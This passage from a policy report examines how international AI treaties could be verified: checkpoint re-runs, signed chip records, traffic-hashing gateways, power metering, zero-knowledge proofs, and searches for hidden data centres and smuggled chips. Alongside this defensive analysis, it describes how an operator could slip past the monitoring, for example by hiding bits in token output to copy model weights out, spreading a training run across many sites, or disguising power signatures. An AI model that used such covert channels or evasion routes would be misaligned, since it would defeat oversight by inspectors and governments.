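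The inspectors then choose some segments of the run at random, each lasting from one checkpoint to the next. They load the first checkpoint onto chips they trust, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the second checkpoint. For a finished model, they can ask it a sample of the recorded questions again and compare the answers.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 segments, 20 of them are false, and the inspectors re-run 100. The chance that they miss all 20 is

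(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) = 0.12,

with one factor for each false segment. They therefore have about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

This assumes that the operator handed over all the hashes before the draw and could not predict which segments the inspectors would choose. It also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-runs exposed false segments only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 64%. If re-runs always worked but the cheat needed to falsify only two segments, the chance would be 19%. Re-running segments also can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log.

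In the example, re-running a tenth of the log would occupy 1,000 H100s for 29 days. But the chance of detection depends mainly on the number of segments re-run, and hardly at all on their share of the log. If the operator cut the same run into a million segments and 2% were false, re-running 100 of them would still give an 87% chance of finding a false one, with a tiny fraction of the computing. But the operator would have to store far more checkpoints.

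Even a successful re-run does not quite prove that the training took place, because someone who never did the training might construct a record that passes. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make this harder, such as requiring the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint fits the most recent data unusually well, as a real one does. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and new attacks might defeat them.

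The random-order condition also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data during training, which is common in post-training. This is a serious limitation because the method is best suited to pre-training, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use far more computing for post-training.

### Why honest re-runs can differ

AI chips round their results, so the order of the calculations can affect the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. Adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. An AI chip splits large sums into many parts, and the order in which it adds them can vary from one run to the next. Two runs of the same calculation can therefore give slightly different numbers even when nobody has cheated. In a language model, a tiny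 difference can change one word and then everything after it.

The inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept, because accepting very little will lead them to accuse honest operators and accepting too much will let false work pass.

For finished models this problem looks solvable. Baker and colleagues list six causes of differing answers and a remedy for each. The remedies include recording the random numbers the model used, re-running the same questions in the same batch, and calculating in whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems already produce identical output when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed.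 Training is harder to reproduce exactly, although in some experiments the variation between honest runs was small compared with the discrepancies that indicate a false declaration.

Under a treaty between rivals, inspectors may not trust the chips they need to repeat a computation exactly. American inspectors checking work done on Huawei chips, for example, would need Huawei chips, which might have hidden functions. They could instead translate the code to run on chips they trust, but would probably have to accept larger differences between their results and the original ones.

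### Chips that sign a record of their work

The most direct evidence would come from the chips that did the computing. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which code and data went into each job and which model came out, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The chip could also keep a count of its records, so inspectors would notice if the operator deleted one. If the security held, this layer would serve all three subgoals with less guesswork than any other.

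Some AI chips already offer a related feature, a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off mode where an approved program works on data that even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides can examine the program in advance. The operator then supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and only the signed result comes out. In the only pilot Baker and colleagues describe, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, to run safety tests confidentially this way. The pilot shows that the procedure can work between a government and a willing company, but it would be much harder with a hostile state that owns the data centre.

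The weakness is the chip's security, because anyone who extracted its secret key could forge records. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers can't normally repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

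*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that trusted execution environments are fast but require trust in the chip's vendor. Under a US-China treaty, China would have to trust Nvidia and the US would have to trust Huawei. Chinese officials are reportedly already suspicious of Nvidia's H200.

A simpler feature would be a meter in the chip that counts operations. H100s have counters that could do this, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they were designed to find faults and software can access them. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The main difficulty is protecting them from an owner with plenty of time and good equipment.

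Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show when someone has tampered with them, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than chips that are tamper-proof. This standard is more realistic, but it requires inspectors to visit and examine a sample of the chips.

### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could record the data passing between the operator's chips instead of relying on the chips themselves. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. A network tap, which is a device placed on the connection, can copy some of this traffic for inspectors to check against the declared job.

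The taps would have to keep only random samples of the traffic, because a connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are often about ten times faster and use proprietary designs. Tapping them would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues also describe a basic gap in the method, because nobody yet knows how to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

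In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed recording data at an easier point, the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Their gateway device computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors can later demand any part of it to check in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

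The device must also stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic. It replaces the parts of each packet's address information that could carry a signal, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing. The replacement values must be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Each side's machine therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

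In this design, neither government has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because passive splitters, which only divide the light in an optical fibre, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only correct hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered the hashes.

The main leak comes from the small differences between honest re-runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could reach 40 million bits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in less than three days. This is a worst case, which assumes that every chip is busy and the operator fully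 controls the output. Software that made the answers exactly reproducible would remove most of this leak. The researchers estimate that another leak amounts to only about 1,000 bits a day, at which rate copying the same model would take 22 million years.

The gateway would also reveal little about what happens inside the building. A secretly trained model could stay there and work on problems whose answers are very short, such as the location of a flaw in a rival's software. And the method fails if there is any other way to communicate with the outside, so inspectors would have to check the whole site.

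So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. This gap is less worrying because other researchers have already built hardware that cleans traffic at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which would be a cheap way for governments to learn whether a treaty was practical.

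### What a power meter can show

An undeclared job would use chip time and electricity, so inspectors could total both and check whether the declared work accounts for them. In the example, 10,000 chips provide 6.96 million chip-hours in 29 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 6.94 million chip-hours if the chips work at 40% of their top speed, which leaves almost no chip time for another job.

But the inspectors don't know that the speed was 40%. A skilled operator might have reached 50%, done the declared run in 5.56 million chip-hours and had a fifth of the total left for something else. If the inspectors assume 50% to be safe, an honest operator who reached only 40% can't account for that fifth. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors could help such operators become more efficient. That would solve the accounting problem but would also give valuable skills to a competitor.

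A power meter could supply independent evidence, because it can sit outside the chips and the operator's software can't alter its readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much such a meter can establish. They measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. Even within a single number format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending on conditions that an outside meter can't detect. A high reading may therefore come from energy-intensive declared work alone, or from less intensive declared work plus hidden computation.

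They turned this into a limit on hidden work. Let h be the share of the chip's full capacity that the declared work uses. With their measurements, the hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

The first limit comes from energy, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much electricity it should have used. The second comes from time, because more declared work leaves less time for anything else. The factor of 2 is there because the chip can do simpler operations twice as fast as the declared ones.

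The two limits meet at 1.16, when h is 0.42. With only a power meter, the inspectors could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity, almost three times the declared work. A real cheat might not be able to exploit every uncertainty at once, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a case in which at least 41% stayed hidden.

The result is much better when inspectors know more. The figure falls to 5.9% if they can re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed and the treaty imposes the other restrictions considered in the study. The formula also shows that a busy data centre is easier to check than a half-empty one, because the second limit falls to zero when declared work uses all the capacity. A power meter is therefore worth installing as a supplement to re-running, but can't replace it.

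Even 5.9% may be too much for a large site. If the same limit applied to the 100,000 H100s at the data centre in Texas, 5.9% of their capacity over a month would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the training cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Since the energy for honest work can vary by a factor of two, the site's use of 8% more electricity than its declared work required would prove very little either way. These figures come from one older type of chip, and the study looked at total energy rather than its pattern over time, which might reveal more.

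#### Recognising the type of job

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a cluster is running from patterns in its power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to fool the classifiers, and Kimpson and colleagues cite later work in which classifiers were less accurate on disguised jobs.

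Even 95% accuracy would be too low to support an accusation. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them are forbidden training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of permitted ones. It would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 500. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement because it can distinguish training from inference, but not permitted training from forbidden training.

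Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a physical restriction that would make some of this guesswork unnecessary. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. Each group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little bandwidth, but the groups could not exchange the huge volumes of data that ordinary large-scale training requires. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The restriction would probably do less to prevent post-training, since much of it consists of generating text with the model.

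### What cryptographic proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace both the trusted chip and the re-run. It lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the private data used in it.

The operator first writes the calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the values in them, much as with a hash. The verifier then sends random challenges, which false equations almost never pass. For example, two different polynomials of degree 100 can have the same value at no more than 100 points. If the verifier picks one of 10¹⁸ points at random, a false polynomial has at most one chance in 10¹⁶ of matching the true one at that point.

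Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. Xia and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed one text of about 2,000 tokens. Proving a single small step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

At the first of these speeds, proving a whole training run of 10²⁴ operations would take 100,000 A100s about five years, while the training itself would take 1,000 H100s a month. This is a rough extrapolation, but no plausible error would make the method practical for complete runs today.

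The proofs require so much computing partly because AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to cover every intermediate result, and storing these for one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory. Specialised hardware could help, but only three of the 20 designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tried on any machine-learning task, and none on a language model.

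The computation needed for proofs about finished models may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues list one vendor's claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, though the source is a blog post that wasn't peer reviewed. Auditors could also ask for proof of a narrower fact, such as how well a particular checkpoint performs on questions they choose. One such audit of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation it covered, and the time doesn't grow with the length of the training.

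Even if proofs took less computing power to produce, the inspectors would still need network records or sensors. A valid proof shows that the declared calculation is correct, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else that month.

### Keeping models secret during inspection

Re-running a job requires the model, the code and the data, which are the secrets a company most wants to keep. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they can rely on the results. The operator controls the space around the computers, blocks radio signals, watches the inspectors at work and searches people on the way out, so that everything needed for the check can be brought in while only a small amount of information can leave.

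If each test produces only "pass" or "fail", 100 tests reveal at most 100 bits. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. Even a dishonest inspector could therefore extract almost none of the model through the results, but might learn something useful about its abilities.

The same cluster could test whether a model complies with the treaty, which is the second subgoal. The inspectors would compare hashes to confirm that they are testing the model the company uses, and they could keep their questions secret so that the company couldn't prepare the model for them. It is harder to decide how flexible the tests should be. A fixed program reveals the least but may miss anything its designers did not foresee. Human auditors can follow up a suspicious result, but they remember what they see. AI auditors might combine the advantages of both, since the operator could erase their memory afterwards,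 but both governments would have to trust the same AI system.

Taps and sensors could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, identical devices with published designs, and both sides would take apart a random sample. The operator would also limit what the devices could transmit. Like the managed access that chemical companies negotiated, these rules would let inspectors answer an agreed question and little else.

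Coe and Vaynman's ideal inspection would reveal only whether a state is complying. Hashes and trusted clusters come closer to that ideal than visits to missile bases could. But the inspectors still have to enter the building, where they will learn how many chips it has and how someone might attack it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their missile bases were.

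The privacy of people who use AI systems has received less attention. Operators would have to keep users' questions and the finished model's answers for as long as the agreement required, so that inspectors could check the answers later. These records would include medical and legal conversations, many from users in countries outside the treaty. Encryption and secure facilities would reduce the risk of theft, but the archive would still be an attractive target for any intelligence service.

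### What could be ready within a year

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors who can walk through a data centre don't need chips that report their location. The table combines Scher and Thiergart's estimates with later ones.

| Method | What governments would need | Likely timing |
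|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, cloud companies' billing records | Access to sites and records | Could start at once |
| Basic power metering | Meters that both sides have checked | Within a year |
| Re-running samples from finished models | A small trusted cluster and reproducible software | A trial within a year |
| Gateway that hashes outside traffic | Hardware prototype, then attempts to defeat it | A demonstration within a year, reliable use later |
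| Slow links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing equipment | Probably one to two years |
| Secure processors beside existing chips | New devices and tamper-evident cases | Up to two years to design and test, then installation |
| Taps on links between individual chips | Redesigned hardware around the chips | Several years |
| Meters and secure record-keeping in the chip | New chips | About five to eight years |

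The timings for trials of re-running and of the gateway are the most uncertain, because they assume that both governments want the trials to succeed. Cooperation would also make the early methods look better than they are, since a gateway that works in a friendly demonstration may fail when an intelligence service attacks it. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots first, then having the best available experts try to defeat them, and only then manufacturing in quantity.

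Funding has been scarce. Research grants for the secure processors in the table totalled $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s. Baker and colleagues expected funders to then spend another $2 million to $10 million on various hardware safeguards.

Ansari cites research estimating that new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If a programme began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated in a few companies for only about that long. At present, governments could reach most of the world's AI chips by persuading Nvidia, its main competitors and TSMC to adopt a common design. If China completes its own supply chain first, Huawei will also have to adopt the design, and American inspectors will need a way to check that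 it has.

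## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors could check every chip in a country's declared data centres and still miss a forbidden training run in a building they don't know about. To find it, they would have to look for the building, for chips that are unaccounted for, or for people willing to tell them about it.

### How big a hidden programme would be

Suppose a government wants to do a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, in 100 days. That would need about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their full speed. Including servers, network equipment and cooling, each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need roughly 40 megawatts (MW), about as much as 30,000 American homes.

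A 40 MW data centre is much smaller than the leading ones. xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips. Still, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 MW. Other industries have more sites with power use similar to a 40 MW data centre's. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night.

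The lower a treaty sets its limit on training compute, the smaller the sites inspectors have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Forbidden run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Similar in size or power use to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Three shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | A large hospital |
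| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Half an average US cryptocurrency mine |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | A large aluminium smelter |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the lowest of these limits, so its inspectors would have to find three containers in a country the size of China.

### Satellite images and heat

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI uses these images to map large sites, and older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check states' nuclear declarations and plan inspections.

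Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. Cooling explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a supermarket or hotel.

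That was only one test, and nobody had tried to hide the buildings. A government could put its chips in a factory that already had cooling towers, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. In Syria, American analysts had seen a large building near the Euphrates in satellite images but couldn't confirm its purpose until 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside showing a nuclear reactor.

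Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. But paper mills also give off heat, and an operator can spread a data centre's heat out. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied an extreme case, a site with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, it would usually warm the surface too little for satellites to detect.

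Teague and colleagues still think the sea is a bad place to hide a data centre. Only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables it would need, and satellites can track those ships. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A government would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in and deliveries attract no attention.

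### Electricity records

A data centre's power use is high and nearly constant, whereas offices and shops use much less at night. A power company could list every customer with a steady load above 10 MW, and inspectors could ask each one what it does. Economists already use electricity data to check official growth figures. Lowering the threshold to catch small sites would make the list unmanageable, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. A rival's power companies would also have to cooperate, or spies would have to steal their records, and a site with its own gas turbines might not appear in those records.

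A power meter that takes rapid readings might distinguish AI training from a paper mill. The chips in a training run alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, so their power use repeatedly rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a detector could recognise training in five-minute recordings of power use when the operator tried to disguise it. Against one disguise, the detector recognised the hardest-to-detect runs in only 8% to 20% of recordings, while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings from sites that weren't training.

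Flagging even 8% of recordings could be enough to detect a long run. A hundred days contain 28,800 such recordings, so an innocent site would set off about 290 alarms and a disguised run at least 2,300. But another statistical test in the same study would never have flagged 25 of the runs, however long the monitoring lasted. Inspectors would also need a meter on the right power line, so this method is better for checking a suspicious site than for finding one.

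### Spreading a run across many sites

The government could divide its 29,000 chips among 29 buildings, each with 1,000 chips and a load of 1.4 MW, and satellites would probably not detect any of the buildings.

Training is hard to split between buildings because the chips ordinarily combine their results after every step, and a step might take only ten seconds. For a model with 500 billion weights, this could mean sending a terabyte between sites each time, which takes 13 minutes on a connection of ten billion bits a second. Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If the sites did this every 500 steps, they would train for more than 80 minutes before each 13-minute transfer. The method usually makes training somewhat less efficient, but a government that cares most about secrecy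 may accept that.

Scattering a programme across more sites protects it from satellites better than from informers, because more sites also mean more landlords, guards and technicians who might inform. If each building had only a 2% chance of discovery in a year, independent of the others, inspectors would have a 44% chance (1 − 0.98²⁹) of finding at least one of the 29 that year.

One of the main reasons Scher and Thiergart give for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres is that training can be distributed across sites. They warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so a treaty may have to cover fairly small sites.

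### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track than buildings because nearly all of them come from a few factories. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a declared data centre, much as nuclear inspectors follow plutonium. They would also have to look for hidden chips inside declared sites. Baker suggests comparing the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and watching the exits of rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

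Public records already show who owns most leading AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for 34 runs like the one in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings.

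Smugglers account for some of the gap. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip, and quotes a Chinese founder's estimate that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024. Sellers relabelled shipments as tea or toys. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle "billions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At $50,000 each, the hidden programme's 29,000 chips would cost about $1.45 billion, so one smuggling ring could have supplied them all if the charges are right.

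Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip that is resold passes through both stages, so the two estimates can be checked against each other. Both estimates depend on indictments and press investigations, which miss the most careful smugglers.

Foreigners have no sales records for the chips that China makes itself, but they do have some for the memory inside them. Huawei still depends on foreign memory, so its suppliers' records could help estimate how many chips it makes, apart from those using stockpiled or smuggled memory. This check will weaken as China makes more memory. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips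 is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore know which Chinese factories to watch once a treaty began, but not exactly how many chips had already left them.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A small device in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Beijing.

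Nvidia has developed optional software that shows which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But in March 2026 the US chip industry's trade association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports a tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private that tracking was feasible but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

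The Chip Security Act passed a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March. That version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence law, which Congress had not yet passed. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report chips' locations for American audits.

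These measures are meant to stop smuggling and would do only part of a treaty's job, because they would help Washington locate chips abroad without helping Beijing locate chips in the United States. China also distrusts the idea. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. This suspicion has some basis in history. CNAS (2024) cites the Clipper chip, a security device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for officials to read private data. For both powers to accept a location check, it would need to have a published design, reveal only a chip's general location, and have no off switch.

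#### Chips already sold

About 20 million chips are already in use, and most have no mandatory location check. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says working prototypes of such checks exist on H100s, so a software update might cover many of the chips in use. But smugglers won't install the update, so a treaty would have to begin with a deadline for declaring existing chips. Inspectors could then compare serial numbers with sales records and ask buyers about any missing chips. Promising not to punish late declarations might get more chips declared than threatening punishment would.

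Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the treaty. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips broke. In the first years, though, better training methods would probably increase the stock's capability faster than breakdowns reduced it.

How dangerous this stock is depends on the treaty. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposed US-China deal. Its designers say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The other 1% would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times what the hidden programme needs. The designers argue that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but this is a good answer only if the treaty lets the open projects keep advancing. Friedman adds, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political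 Feasibility*, that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A hidden data centre could do without cooling towers more easily than without engineers, electricians, guards and someone to buy the chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 33%. With 100 people, it falls to 18%. If AI took over more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know, so the site would be easier to keep secret.

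Rewards for informants can help against chip smuggling. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and the bill then went to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A reward means less to someone whose own government runs the secret project and who may be punished for reporting it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him.

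Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for a whistleblower. If 100 of a company's 2,000 engineers know about a hidden site, 50 randomly chosen interviews have a better than 90% chance of including at least one of them. But that person may lie convincingly, and the government may have kept the staff who work on the site off the company's list. Inspectors may also have trouble interviewing people in private. In Iraq in early 2003, UN inspectors struggled to get scientists to talk without an Iraqi official present.

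Intelligence services can look for a site of any size without permission. They can read messages, recruit insiders and follow purchases of chips or electrical transformers. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their spies had watched the site for years. But other governments can't easily check secret evidence, and after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 many would not accept it on trust.

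### Combining the evidence

Suppose a hidden programme has a 30% chance of discovery by satellite in a year, a 40% chance through chip records and a 20% chance through human sources. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.66.

A government careful enough to disguise its building will probably also buy its chips carefully and choose loyal staff, so the detection methods will tend to fail together. Suppose half of all cheats are careless, and satellites, chip records and human sources have a 50%, 65% and 35% chance of catching them. The other half are careful, and the chances are 10%, 15% and 5%. The averages are still 30%, 40% and 20%, but the combined chance of discovery falls to 58%, and for a careful cheat it is only 27%. If satellites and human sources caught only programmes that chip records would catch anyway, the combined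 chance would be 40%.

Methods can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Digging a data centre into a mountain hides it from satellites but takes more workers, any of whom might reveal it. If the three methods caught entirely different programmes, together they would catch 90% of programmes.

These chances are for a full year. If the 66% is spread evenly over the year, inspectors have only a 26% chance of finding the site during a 100-day run. Another four months to search, during construction, would raise this to about 48%, so it matters a great deal whether they notice the building work and the missing chips.

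An alarm can also be false. Suppose 5% of suspected states are cheating, inspectors detect 66% of those, and they wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent ones. The chance that an accused state is really cheating is

(0.05 × 0.66) / (0.05 × 0.66 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.41.

Most alarms would therefore be false. Adding methods could make this worse, because each produces its own false alarms. If each of the three methods wrongly flagged 5% of innocent states, together they would flag about 14%, and only one alarm in five would be correct.

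The result also depends heavily on how common cheating is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret nuclear weapons programme in a given year. At that rate, if monitoring had a 66% chance of detecting a programme and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection before any punishment. If inspectors recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly condemn 5% of innocent sites, a positive finding would raise the probability of a real violation from 41% to 93%. This is a strong reason for a treaty to guarantee quick access to undeclared places. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets either great power veto that access.

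### When monitoring becomes repression

Human sources may be the best way to find a small site, but methods that rely on them are also the easiest to abuse. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the current course is riskier. A government could use the agreement's records of where AI researchers work to stop them from emigrating, or read a critic's messages and claim that the treaty required it. It could also set up a fake whistleblower line to find disloyal staff. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detectors, which might make interviews more reliable, could also be abused.

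Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that rules on chips need not lead to a surveillance state, but accepts that enforcement can cause harm, as when America's drug laws led to police raids without warning. The argument is more convincing for chips than for people, because a register of chips mostly burdens the companies that own them, while a register of researchers affects where they can live and whom they can talk to.

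Inspectors could choose interviewees at random, so that a summons would not mark anyone as a suspect, and limit their questions to unreported computing. Whistleblowers could report directly to foreign inspectors. The draft treaty's offer of asylum helps only people who can leave their country, so a treaty could also forbid governments to confiscate AI researchers' passports and make any confiscation grounds for an inspection.

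## The United Nations, other states and the question of who inspects

A treaty could give inspectors the right to enter data centres and interview engineers, but no international body employs such inspectors today. The United States rejects a global regulator. China wants a larger role for the UN but has not publicly offered to admit inspectors. Other governments can't force either country to accept inspections, though they control several things that inspections would need.

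### What other states can offer

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply much of the equipment, chips, memory and materials used for AI. Their companies' records would help inspectors work out how many chips exist, and their governments could stop supplying a country that broke a treaty. China would not consider them neutral, because all four depend on the United States for their security.

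Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is the hardest case, because it isn't a UN member and Beijing would object if it signed a treaty as a state. The IAEA has dealt with the same problem since Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971. It still inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under older agreements that involve the United States, but it doesn't treat Taiwan as a state. TSMC could report its production to an AI inspectorate on a similar basis.

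Countries that host data centres control access to them. If a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, neither China nor the United States can send inspectors to the site unless Malaysia agrees. Malaysia could also collect the site's records itself and give both governments identical copies.

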